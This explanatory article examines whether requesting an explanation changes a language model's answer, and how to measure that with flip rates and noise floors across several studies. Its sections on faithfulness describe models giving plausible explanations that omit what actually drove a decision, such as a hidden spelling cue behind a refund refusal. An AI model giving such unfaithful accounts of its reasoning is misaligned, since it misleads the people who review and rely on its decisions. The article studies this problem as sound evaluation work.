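# Does asking a language model to explain its answer change the answer, and can the explanation be trusted?

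## What happens when a language model is asked to explain an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, including by answering a question. People increasingly use these programs to support decisions. Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that when the stakes are high, people also want to know how the program arrived at its answer, so that they can judge how far to rely on it. A self-explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. A user can get one by adding a single line to the prompt.

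Asking a language model to explain its answer can change the answer. Researchers have measured this effect by running the same cases with and without the request. The explanation can also leave out what actually produced the answer. Both possibilities follow from the way a language model generates text.

### Tokens and chance

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a neural network takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the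 end. Each new token therefore depends on both the prompt and the model's own output up to that point.

A language model draws the i-th token from the distribution P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)). By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole passage is the product of these conditional probabilities, one for each token (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical input gives identical output. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) lists temperature and the phrasing of the prompt as influences on which token comes next.

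An answer is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible answers. Suppose a model must continue a prompt with APPROVE or REFUSE, each a single token, and gives APPROVE a probability of 0.7. Over a hundred runs, about seventy replies will approve. Temperature is a number τ that divides the network's raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities. With two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/τ, so the 70% becomes about 84% at τ = 0.5, and approval is almost certain at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the replies more consistent without changing the network's scores.

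A low temperature can also make a small shift look large. If a change in the prompt lowers the probability of approval from 0.52 to 0.48, sampling at τ = 1 produces about four fewer approvals in a hundred runs, while greedy decoding goes from approving in every run to refusing in every run.

### Three ways to ask about a refund

A shop takes back unopened goods within 30 days. A customer asks to return unopened headphones on day 33 and writes that she has been in hospital. A language model is given the shop's policy and her message, followed by one of three instructions.

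| Format | Last line of the prompt | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Reply with APPROVE or REFUSE only. | REFUSE |
| Answer-first | Reply with APPROVE or REFUSE, then give one sentence of reasons. | REFUSE. The return period ended three days ago. |
| Reason-first | Give one sentence of reasons, then reply with APPROVE or REFUSE. | The customer missed the deadline because she was in hospital. APPROVE |

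Answer-first and reason-first prompts both ask for an answer and the reasons for it, but in a different order. The literature has several names for them. Sun calls them predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use "post-hoc" for reasons that follow the answer and "chain of thought" for reasons that precede it. Chain of thought generally means reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, whether or not the user sees it.

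Many prompts unintentionally leave open whether the model should answer or explain first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked models to choose between two gambles and to reply with the letter of their choice "plus one brief sentence for explanation". Either could come first, and they list the order of deciding and explaining among the factors they did not separate. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, note that recent large models for images and text increasingly tend to write the reasons first. If the same is true of text-only models, a prompt that doesn't specify the order may get the answer first from an older model and the reasons first from its replacement.

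A template can fix whether the model writes its answer or its explanation first. The answer-first prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires a JSON object, a structured record that other software can read, with an "answer" field above an "explanation" field. The order of the fields normally makes no difference to the program that later reads the record, but it determines what the model writes first, because the model fills in the fields from top to bottom. A developer who moves "explanation" to the top to tidy the template has therefore switched from answer-first to reason-first. Anyone who wants to compare the two orders can copy the prompts in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which vary only the order of the output and keep the task description, the answer format and the evaluation criteria the same.

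### How the request can act on the answer

In the answer-first format, the model gives its verdict before any reasons. The verdict still depends on the prompt, which now includes the words "then give one sentence of reasons". If c is the case, r is the instruction and y is the answer, a direct answer is drawn from p(y | c, r_direct) and an answer-first verdict is drawn from p(y | c, r_answer-first). These two distributions may differ.

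Asking for an explanation could change a model's answer even when the answer comes first, because the model may be preparing for the text that follows. Turpin points out in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) that training favours internal representations that help with all later tokens as well as the next one. When the model picks APPROVE or REFUSE, its internal state can therefore already reflect the need for a justification afterwards. A refusal under a thirty-day rule is easier to justify in one sentence than an exception, so asking for a one-sentence explanation might make refusal more likely. That is a guess about this example, but the general point that the request can change the answer depends only on the request being part of the input.

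The usual notation can hide the fact that a request for an explanation can be part of the input. Sun writes predict-then-explain as drawing the answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then drawing the explanation from a distribution that depends on both x and y, with separate parameters for the two steps. If separate components carry out the two steps, the one that answers doesn't have to receive the request for an explanation. When a single prompt asks one language model for both, x includes the request from the start. Users may not see the request, because operators commonly put a system prompt, a standing instruction, before whatever the user types, and the model treats the whole string as one context. A shop that adds "always justify your decision" to its system prompt has changed the input for every customer.

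Putting the reasons first gives the request a second and more direct way to act. Let x be the whole prompt, t the reasons and y the answer. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *CRAFT*, a paper on small language models for mobile networks, write the process as

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

The model samples reasons t given the prompt x, then samples an answer y given both. The overall probability of an answer is the sum of p(t | x) p(y | x, t) over all the reasons the model might have written.

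Some invented numbers show what this can do to the refund. Suppose that in 60% of draws the model writes a sentence about the missed deadline, and in 40% a sentence about the hospital stay. After the deadline sentence it approves 10% of the time, and after the hospital sentence 95% of the time. The overall chance of approval is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44. A model that approved seventy times in a hundred as a direct answer now approves forty-four times on the same facts. Most of the chance has moved as well: once the sentence is in the text the verdict is nearly settled, so the draw that matters is the draw of the reason. (The reasons can also be idle. If p(y | x, t) is the same whatever t happens to be, the model could have written anything.)

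Gajjar and Shah also describe self-consistency, which samples several sets of reasons and adopts the answer that most of them reach. With the numbers above, a vote over enough samples would come out as REFUSE. Voting makes the verdict more stable but harder to explain, because no single set of reasons produced the majority and 44% of the draws ended in approval.

When a conversational model answers first and explains afterwards, the text of the explanation cannot have caused the answer. The model predicts each word only from the words before it, so information flows from left to right, as Jurafsky and Martin put it.

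The order in which the software draws the tokens determines whether the reasons can influence the answer or the answer can influence the reasons. The algebra alone does not show this, since any joint distribution of reasons t and answer y given a prompt x factorises both ways: p(t | x) p(y | x, t) equals p(y | x) p(t | x, y). If someone edits the reasons in a reason-first reply and lets the model carry on from there, the answer may change, whereas editing the reasons in a finished answer-first reply leaves the answer above them unchanged.

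An explanation written after REFUSE did not cause that answer, but the consideration it describes may have. If the words "day 33" pushed the network towards refusal, a later sentence about the missed deadline reports a real cause. A model may also write REFUSE, set out the facts, and then correct itself to APPROVE. That reply contains two answers, and the explanation could have affected only the second. Software that reads only the first word will record REFUSE, although a human reader would take the answer to be APPROVE.

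Reasons can also affect the next case. If the shop handles another late return in the same conversation, the context already includes a refusal and a sentence about the return period. Worked examples in a prompt can steer a model without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and an earlier decision can act as such an example. A bare REFUSE would also stay in the context, but the reasons add a rule that the model can apply again. The model may treat the next customer more strictly than it would have if her case had come first. Starting a new conversation for each case removes this influence, provided the software does not copy earlier text into the new prompt.

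### Models that reason before they reply

So far, "a direct answer" has meant an answer without any written reasoning. This definition fits conversational models, which are not trained to reason at length before answering, but not reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought first. Jurafsky and Martin describe this training as a fourth stage, after those that teach a model to predict text, follow instructions and match human preferences. In the fourth stage, developers train the model on tasks that take several steps and have a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles. Ge and colleagues classify GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat as conversational models.

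A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, h, before its visible reply. When it is asked for only APPROVE or REFUSE, the process is still p(h | x) p(y | x, h), and the model may have written pages of reasoning before the one word the user sees. Comparing answers with and without a requested explanation therefore tests different things on the two types of model. On a conversational model in the reason-first format, it compares some written reasoning with none. On a reasoning model, both sides have a chain of thought, and one also has a visible explanation. The request probably matters less on a reasoning model, because the verdict already rests on a long text the model wrote. It can still matter, because the instruction is in the prompt while the model writes h.

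If the prompt asks for an answer followed by reasons, a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, then the verdict, then an explanation t drawn from p(t | x, h, y). The explanation is new text that may follow the chain of thought closely or may give a tidier reason that played little part in it. The provider may show the user all of the chain of thought, a summary of it, or none of it. A summary can omit the step that decided the verdict. Whoever is accountable for the refund needs to know whether the text in the file is the chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation written after the verdict, because only the chain of thought existed when the model produced the verdict.

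Sun notes that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to improve performance on multi-step problems. People read it as an explanation because it happens to be readable.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the answer. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the model refuses the headphones return and cites the missed deadline. This is plausible, because the policy allows thirty days and the request came on day 33. Now suppose the customer's message was full of spelling mistakes, and the model would have approved the same request without them. The spelling then affected the decision, so an explanation that mentions only the deadline is unfaithful, even though every statement in it is true.

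This is why an ordinary review of the file will not catch the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a plausible explanation as one judged to be factually correct and logically coherent, and the deadline sentence is both. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. "Refused because of the spelling" would be faithful, but no manager would accept it as grounds. Chen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, though hardly anyone could use them to predict its next answer. Sun adds a separate quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader do something, such as decide when to overrule the model.

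Turpin gives three reasons to expect a model's explanations to be plausible but unfaithful by default. Training objectives do not explicitly reward a model for accurately reporting the causes of its behaviour. Training on human preferences may reward explanations that merely look good to raters. The human explanations in the training text are also incomplete, and are often written more to persuade than to record how someone reached a decision.

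Gajjar and Shah argue that it helps to put the reasons first, because reasons written before the answer can influence it, whereas nothing ties reasons written afterwards to whatever drove the decision. This is a real advantage, but the reasons can still leave out part of the cause. Turpin splits the cause of a reason-first answer into two parts, the written explanation and whatever led the model to write it, and the reader sees only the explanation. In the refund case, the spelling mistakes may lead the model to write about the deadline rather than the hospital stay, and the sentence about the deadline then leads to REFUSE. Changing that sentence would have changed the verdict, but it omits the spelling mistakes. Turpin also suggests that a model may hold an internal guess at the answer before it writes any reasons, and that the guess then shapes the reasons. In that case the reasons justify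 a verdict the model was already leaning towards, even though they come before the answer.

A model that writes its reasons before its answer may have learned to do so from reasons written to justify a known answer, as in CRAFT's training method. Gajjar and Shah give a larger model the correct label and have it write reasons that justify the label. They keep those reasons only if the same model, prompted afresh without the label, can recover it from the data and the reasons together. A small model then learns from these examples to write its reasons first. The filter shows that the reasons fit the correct label, but not that they describe how any model would have reached it unaided, because the model that wrote them had already seen the label.

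Someone can discover that the spelling mistakes affected the verdict only by correcting them, running the case again and seeing the verdict change. Reading the reasons more carefully would not reveal this in either format.

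## How to test whether the request changed the answer

The shop in the refund example can test its own prompt by running a batch of past requests twice, once with the direct prompt and once with the prompt that asks for reasons. The share of requests whose verdict differs between the two runs is the flip rate. A model that samples its answers sometimes gives different verdicts even when the prompt is the same, so the shop also needs a noise floor to compare against, which is the flip rate from running the same prompt twice.

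### Setting up the runs

A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the cases before looking at any answers, and include borderline ones.
2. Write a direct, an answer-first and a reason-first prompt that are identical except for the final instruction.
3. Run every case several times in every format, each time in a new conversation, with the model version, temperature and system prompt that the real decisions use.
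4. Alternate the formats, so that no format has an hour or a day to itself.
5. Record the final verdict, and count a refusal or an unreadable reply as an outcome of its own.
6. Work out how often each case ends in approval under each format, then report the flip rates, the direction of the changes and an interval computed over cases.

Comparing direct answers with answer-first answers shows the effect of asking for an explanation, and comparing answer-first answers with reason-first answers shows the effect of the order. Comparing direct answers with reason-first answers mixes the two effects.

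The fourth step guards against a faulty run, which can't be detected with only two batches of runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares fourteen models on 294 queries each and takes its noise floor from two complete runs. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.37%) changed between the runs. If the service that forwards requests to the models had been faulty during one of them, the extra changes would have looked like ordinary randomness. With three or more alternating rounds, a bad round stands out from the others. One model's noise floor also can't be used for another, because one model in this comparison had no changes and another had 32 out of 294, about 11%.

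Some providers return the probability of each token along with the text. The shop can then get the probability of APPROVE from a single run of a conversational model in the direct and answer-first formats. It still has to repeat the reason-first runs, because the model generates new reasons each time.

### Why the raw flip rate is misleading

Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when asked directly and 70% of the time when asked for reasons, and otherwise picks B. Two direct runs disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A direct run and an explained run disagree 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. This 34% overstates the shift, because the request lowered the probability of A by only 20 points. The answer goes from A to B in 27% of pairs and from B to A in 7%, and the difference is the 20 points.

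Subtracting the noise floor is the obvious correction, but it gives 34 − 18 = 16, which is too low. The explained prompt has noise of its own, and in this example it has more: two explained runs disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The average of the two noise floors is 30%. Taking that from 34% leaves 4%, or 0.04, which is the square of 0.2. This always works for a two-way answer. If p and q are the probabilities of A under the two prompts, and the runs are independent, then

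p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Over many cases, the left-hand side gives the average squared shift, and its square root is the typical size of the shift. (With more than two possible answers, the result is half the sum of the squared changes in each answer's probability.)

| Chance of A, direct | Chance of A, explained | Two direct runs differ | Two explained runs differ | Direct and explained differ | Real shift |
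|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 32% | 20% | −20 points |
| 90% | 70% | 18% | 42% | 34% | −20 points |
| 60% | 90% | 48% | 18% | 42% | +30 points |

In the bottom row, the request made the model's answers much more consistent across runs, so the flip rate between the formats is lower than the noise floor of the direct prompt. Someone who reran only the direct prompt would conclude that the request had no effect, even though it moved the answer by 30 points. The procedure therefore repeats the explained prompts as well.

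### Changes that cancel

An average approval rate can stay the same while the request changes many individual answers. Suppose that asking for reasons lowers the chance of approval from 90% to 70% for half the shop's cases and raises it from 70% to 90% for the other half. The shop approves 80% of requests either way, so its monthly totals would not show the change, even if all the customers with hospital stays became more likely to get a refund and all the others less likely.

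The flip rate isn't very informative either. It is 34% for both halves, and the noise floor averaged over all the cases is 30%, so the effect looks tiny. The correction above still recovers a typical shift of 20 points, but it doesn't show which cases shifted in which direction. To find that out, the shop needs to run each case enough times to estimate its chance of approval, or have a sensible way of grouping the cases in advance.

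*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) raises a similar objection to flip rates in a setting where users push back on an answer. A single flip rate counts a model that corrects a mistake together with one that gives in to the user. The rate also depends on how close the cases are to the point where the model's answer would change. A shop that tested its prompt on returns made 200 days late would get a flip rate near zero from almost any wording. Because the rate depends on the cases as well as the prompt and the model, anyone who quotes it should say how the cases were chosen. A flip rate also doesn't measure whether the new answers are better, which requires cases with known right answers.

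### More cases or more runs

Repeating a run improves the estimate for that case, but says nothing about how other cases would behave. With N cases and R runs of each case in each format, the standard error of the average shift is

√(b²/N + w²/(N × R))

Here b is the standard deviation of the true shift from case to case, and w² is the variance of the difference between one direct and one explained run. If b = 0.3 and, from the worked example, w² = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.30, then 100 cases run once in each format give a 95% interval of about ±12 points. Running each case ten times in each format narrows the interval to ±7, while running 400 cases once gives ±6 with less than half as many runs. The shop still needs at least two runs of each prompt for the noise floors, but after that it should generally spend its money on new cases.

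The interval has to account for this. A common method, the bootstrap, draws cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Whenever a case is drawn, all its runs have to be included. If the software treats the thousand pairs of runs from a hundred cases as a thousand separate observations, the interval in the example will be ±4 instead of ±7.

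### Rewording as a second control

Adding a request for reasons also changes the wording of the prompt, and rewording can change answers even when the meaning stays the same. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen and Qian, 2026) measured how much results varied with rerunning and with rewording in three hosted models that choose and call software tools. At temperature 0, 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of items ever changed between reruns. When the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, the median standard deviation of the paired differences was 11 to 58 times as large as for reruns.

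Those ratios come from tool calls and may not carry over to refund decisions, but the problem is general. At a low temperature the noise floor is close to zero, so almost any flip rate will exceed it, even one caused by moving a comma. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends estimating noise with repeated runs on fixed inputs and, separately, estimating sensitivity with altered prompts, some of them rewritten by a language model.

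For the shop, this means adding a fourth prompt that asks for a direct answer in different words, such as "Answer with one word, APPROVE or REFUSE." Several such prompts would be better than one. If rewording changes the approval rate by six points and asking for reasons changes it by seven, the shop has learned that the model's answers are sensitive to wording, but very little about the effect of asking for an explanation.

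### A housing survey in three formats

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, tested all three formats on the same questions. They asked models to answer as an American resident with a given political party who either rented or owned a home. The questions were how strongly the resident would support an affordable-housing project an eighth of a mile away and another two miles away, and how the resident would vote on each. Three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered 90 matched prompt sets at a temperature of 0.7. Each set had four questions, giving 360 comparisons with the direct answers for each explanation format.

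| Model | Agreement with direct answer, answer-first | Agreement with direct answer, reason-first | Gap | Less supportive, reason-first | More supportive, reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 points | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 points | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 points | 35.3% | 0.0% |

Asking for reasons after the choice barely changed Qwen's and Gemma's answers, but asking for them first changed a fifth of Qwen's and over a third of Gemma's. The gap column shows the difference in how often the two formats agree with the direct answers. If order made no difference, any gap would be due to chance. The gaps for Qwen and Gemma are too large for that, but Phi's 9.1 points could be chance, since the 360 comparisons come from only 90 sets and the four answers in a set may well change together.

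Cai and colleagues report no repeated direct runs for this comparison, so we can't tell how often a model's choices would change without the request. This matters most for Phi, whose answer-first choices differed from its direct choices 20.6% of the time. The request may have caused those differences, or Phi's choices may have varied just as much between two direct runs.

The answer-first runs still give an upper limit on the noise. Whenever two direct runs differ, an answer-first run must differ from at least one of them. The noise floor therefore can't be more than twice the answer-first flip rate, or about 3% for Gemma, 7% for Qwen and 41% for Phi, give or take sampling error. Gemma's 35.3% and Qwen's 20.6% are far above their limits. Phi's 29.7% is below its limit, so we can't tell from this how much of it is noise. Phi's noise may be lower than 41%, because in the main survey, at the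 same temperature, its answers didn't vary at all in at least half of the combinations of group and question.

Cai and colleagues may already have the missing repeat runs. In a related experiment, they count 16 visible profiles, exactly the number that party and housing status produce by themselves: nine with both, three with party alone, three with housing status alone and one with neither. If the format experiment used the same profiles, the five prompt sets for each combination of profile and question order were the same text run five times. Comparing the direct answers within each group of five would then give the noise floor. The 90 sets would also contain only 18 different prompts, a narrow basis for conclusions about other questions.

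The direction of the changes gives more evidence. Two runs of the same prompt are equally likely to differ in either direction. With Gemma, about 127 answers became less supportive and none became more supportive, and for Qwen the counts were about 66 and 8. Noise doesn't produce splits this uneven. Phi had about 55 changes one way and 52 the other, and its average score moved by only 0.011 on a four-point scale. That result could come from noise alone or from real effects that cancel out.

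Gemma's average support fell by 0.356 points when the reasons came first. Among 843 human respondents, support fell by 0.465 points when the project was an eighth of a mile away instead of two miles. The survey was designed to study this effect of distance, and changing the prompt format lowered Gemma's support by about three quarters as much.

Each run covered all the questions, and Cai and colleagues do not state whether the model wrote its reasons for one question before it answered the next. If it did, the flip rate includes any influence of earlier reasons on later answers. Such influence is plausible because the models were sensitive to what came earlier in the questionnaire. In the main survey, swapping the order of the near and far projects shifted Qwen's difference between owners and renters by 0.367, which is more than the difference itself (0.242). Asking one question per conversation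 would remove the problem, and analysing only the first question in each run would be an easier check.

The reasons also changed with the order. When they came before the choice rather than after it, Qwen mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often, Phi 34 points and Gemma 14 points. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of the reasons caused the changes in support, as a sentence about the deadline led to a refusal in the refund example. A simple link between writing about distance and being less supportive looks unlikely, because Gemma had the smallest increase in mentions and the largest drop in support.

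### Verdicts on Reddit disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) does include repeated runs. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four conversational models, run at a temperature of 0.4, gave one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information.

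With the usual, answer-first prompt, the models had to give a verdict and then a paragraph of explanation. In one variant, they had to explain first. In another, the verdict still came first, but the instructions were in the system prompt. The comparison between answer-first and reason-first is in the results, for 100 unedited posts per model. The 67.6% agreement reported in the abstract is a different comparison, between structured protocols.

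| Model | Any disagreement in three identical runs | Flip rate, reason-first | Flip rate, instructions in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, while self-disagreement across three runs was 4% to 13%. Subtracting the second figure from the first would be wrong, partly because self-disagreement counts a case if any of the three runs differs, which happens more often than a difference between two runs. For example, a model that picks A 90% of the time and B otherwise disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs of runs but in 27% of triples. If no case gets three different verdicts, the rate for pairs is two thirds of the rate for triples, so 8.3% for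 triples becomes about 5.5% for pairs.

The 5.5% noise figure comes from the full collection of posts, where more than half the verdicts blame the other party. For the prompt comparison, van Nuenen and Sachdeva picked 100 posts, with equal numbers from each of the four blame categories according to GPT-4.1's verdicts. Posts where everyone or no one is at fault make up a much larger share of that sample. Those verdicts flipped about half the time when the story was edited, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. The noise floor on the balanced sample is therefore probably well above 5.5%. Three identical runs on those 100 posts would measure it.

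The last column of the table gives a stronger reason to doubt that the 22.8% is an effect of explaining first. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, while keeping the order of verdict and explanation the same, changed almost exactly as many verdicts. (The printed prompts also differ slightly in wording.) For GPT-4.1, the move changed nearly twice as many verdicts as explaining first did. Judging by flip rates alone, explaining first looks like just another prompt change that alters verdicts.

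The two changes shifted the verdicts in opposite directions. The share that blamed exactly one party was 71.0% in the usual format, fell to 67.2% when the explanation came first, and rose to 78.8% when the instructions were in the system prompt. Putting the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts but changed this share by only 3.8 points, so most of the flips either cancelled out or were between verdicts of the same kind.

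None of this measures the effect of asking for an explanation, because every structured prompt included that request. The only prompt without it was the bare post, with no instructions. Its verdicts differed from the usual ones 55.0% of the time, but it also removed the five labels, and the models often replied with advice. Another language model assigned a label to each reply. On a validation set, its labels matched one human rater's 47.5% of the time and the other's 55.9%. An unknown share of the 55.0% must therefore come from the labelling. A prompt to choose one of the five labels, with no other request, would have avoided this.

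The study also suggests, as one might expect, that the format may matter less to reasoning models. Two of its comparisons are fairly well controlled because the models are closely related, and both show only a small difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 did so 61.3% of the time, and its conversational relative V3 58.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in many other ways.

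An improvement of one to three points is small, though these comparisons test the order and placement of instructions, not the request itself. The noise floor comes from the four conversational models, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning models' inconsistency is noise. The models date from early 2025, and it would be rash to assume that current reasoning models behave the same way when the test is easy to repeat.

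The procedure counts failed replies because they can be more common in one format than the other. DeepSeek R1, for example, produced errors in 9.5% of reason-first runs and 0.3% of answer-first runs. If most of the failures were on difficult posts, leaving them out would make the formats look more alike than they are.

### A trolley study without a direct condition

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude that "explanation requirements", along with prompting, significantly shape model behaviour, but their experiment can't support the claim about explanations. They gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley at some cost, under ten moral framings. In all 3,780 calls, the system prompt required an "Answer" field followed by an "Explanation" field, so the experiment has no answers given without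 that requirement for comparison.

Ding and colleagues did vary the moral framing, which had a large effect. Models pulled the lever 82% of the time when told to follow utilitarianism and 31% of the time when told to follow family loyalty. They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning and found, for example, that switching on Qwen's chain of thought raised its rate of pulling the lever from 59% to 66%. Because the prompt asked for an explanation in both conditions, this comparison concerns the effect of reasoning before the answer. The study also collected only one reply for each combination of model, dilemma and framing, so it can't show how much the answers would vary between identical runs. Within a single framing, two changed answers out of 27 are enough to move the rate by seven points. To isolate the effect of asking for an explanation, someone would have to run the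 prompt with and without the "Explanation" field, at least twice each.

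## Short explanations and mathematical explanations in choices between gambles

Ge and colleagues ran the comparison that the trolley study lacks. They asked language models to choose between gambles, to choose and explain in one sentence, or to choose and explain mathematically. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models towards the gamble with the higher average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back.

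One might have expected the opposite, since finding the higher average payoff takes a little math. But the experiment used only three pairs of gambles and didn't control whether the models chose or explained first.

### The gambles and the instructions

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models: seven hosted models from large developers, seven with openly available weights, and six versions of one open family, Olmo 3, from intermediate points in its training. Each question offered two gambles, each of which paid either the amount shown or nothing.

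| Pair | Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected value, A and B | Higher value as gains | Higher value as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many plays, so gamble A in the first pair has an expected value of 0.33 × 100 = 33. An expected-value maximiser is an idealised chooser that always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. When the same numbers are losses, it takes the gamble that loses less on average, so its choice reverses in every pair.

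Some questions stated the odds. Others showed a history for each gamble, a list of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from it. Every pair of gambles appeared as gains and as losses, once with stated odds and eight times with different sets of histories, for a total of 54 questions. Asking each question with the gambles in both orders and with three different instructions gave 324 prompts per model. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 3,240 replies.

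The first of the three instructions asked for "A" or "B" only, the second added "plus one brief sentence for explanation", and the third added "plus a brief mathematical explanation". Under each instruction, 12 questions stated the odds and 96 showed histories.

Ge and colleagues also paid 360 American adults to choose between the gambles, but didn't give them all three instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted to the instructions in the same way.

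### How the experiment scores a model

The score is the Pearson correlation, across questions, between a model's choices and those of an expected-value maximiser. For each question x, p_m(x) is the share of valid replies in which model m picks a reference gamble, say gamble A. The maximiser's share, p_e(x), is always 0 or 1. The correlation is 1 if p_m and p_e rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they move in exactly opposite ways.

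On the 12 questions with stated odds, the maximiser picks gamble A six times and gamble B six times, and the correlation simplifies to

r = (a − b) / 2s

Here a is the model's average share of A choices where A has the higher expected value, b is the same average where B does, and s is the standard deviation of the model's 12 shares. A model that always picks the first gamble in the prompt scores 0, because the two orders cancel out.

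The correlation can rank models differently from a count of how often they take the higher-value gamble. Suppose one model takes it 80% of the time on every question. With ten runs per question, its correlation will be about 0.92. Another model always takes the higher-value gamble on ten questions and never on the other two. It takes that gamble more often overall, 83% of the time, but its correlation is only about 0.7. A request for reasons could therefore raise the correlation while making higher-value choices less frequent. Ge and colleagues report that a second measure, the mean squared difference between the shares, typically led to the same conclusions, but their plot of the explanation results uses correlations.

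### What the requests changed

Over all the questions, the three hosted reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximiser, while the four hosted conversational models had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for the human participants was 0.14, largely because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Showing histories instead of odds moved all the hosted models away from the maximiser, the conversational ones much further than GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-R1.

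The request for an explanation had these effects:

| Models | One sentence, compared with no explanation | Mathematical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most conversational models | Closer to the maximiser | Often further away than with one sentence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | Further away | Further away than with no explanation |
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (reasoning) | Little change | Little change |
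| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | Closer | Further away than with one sentence |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Olmo-3-32B-Think (reasoning) | No difference | Changed |

The paper's abstract describes reasoning models as insensitive to explanations, but this is true of only four of the seven. Its list of findings, which states that explanations affect all models and conversational models more, is closer to the table. Users of any reasoning model outside those four can't assume that asking for an explanation will leave the model's choices unchanged.

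The mathematical explanation did worse than the single sentence, but that doesn't mean it did worse than no explanation. In a set of slides, Ge and colleagues say cautiously that asking for mathematics "doesn't guarantee increasing rationality". The sizes of the effects are hard to judge because the results appear mainly as arrows in a plot.

A separate score, prompt consistency, measures how much the instruction matters. For each question, it takes the gap between the highest and lowest of a model's choice shares under the three instructions, then averages the gaps and subtracts the result from 1. The score also picks up noise. With ten runs per instruction, a model that always chose by tossing a fair coin would have an average gap of about 0.27 and score about 0.73, even though the instruction had no effect on it. A model that always made the same choice would score 1. The conversational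 models were less decisive, so part of their lower consistency is probably randomness. The ten runs would be enough to estimate how much of each model's gap is due to noise and correct for it.

### Does mathematics only make the model wordier?

Ge and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that conversational models lack training in mathematical reasoning, so asking for mathematics may make them write more without choosing better. This could explain why asking for mathematics didn't help, but not why asking for a one-sentence explanation did.

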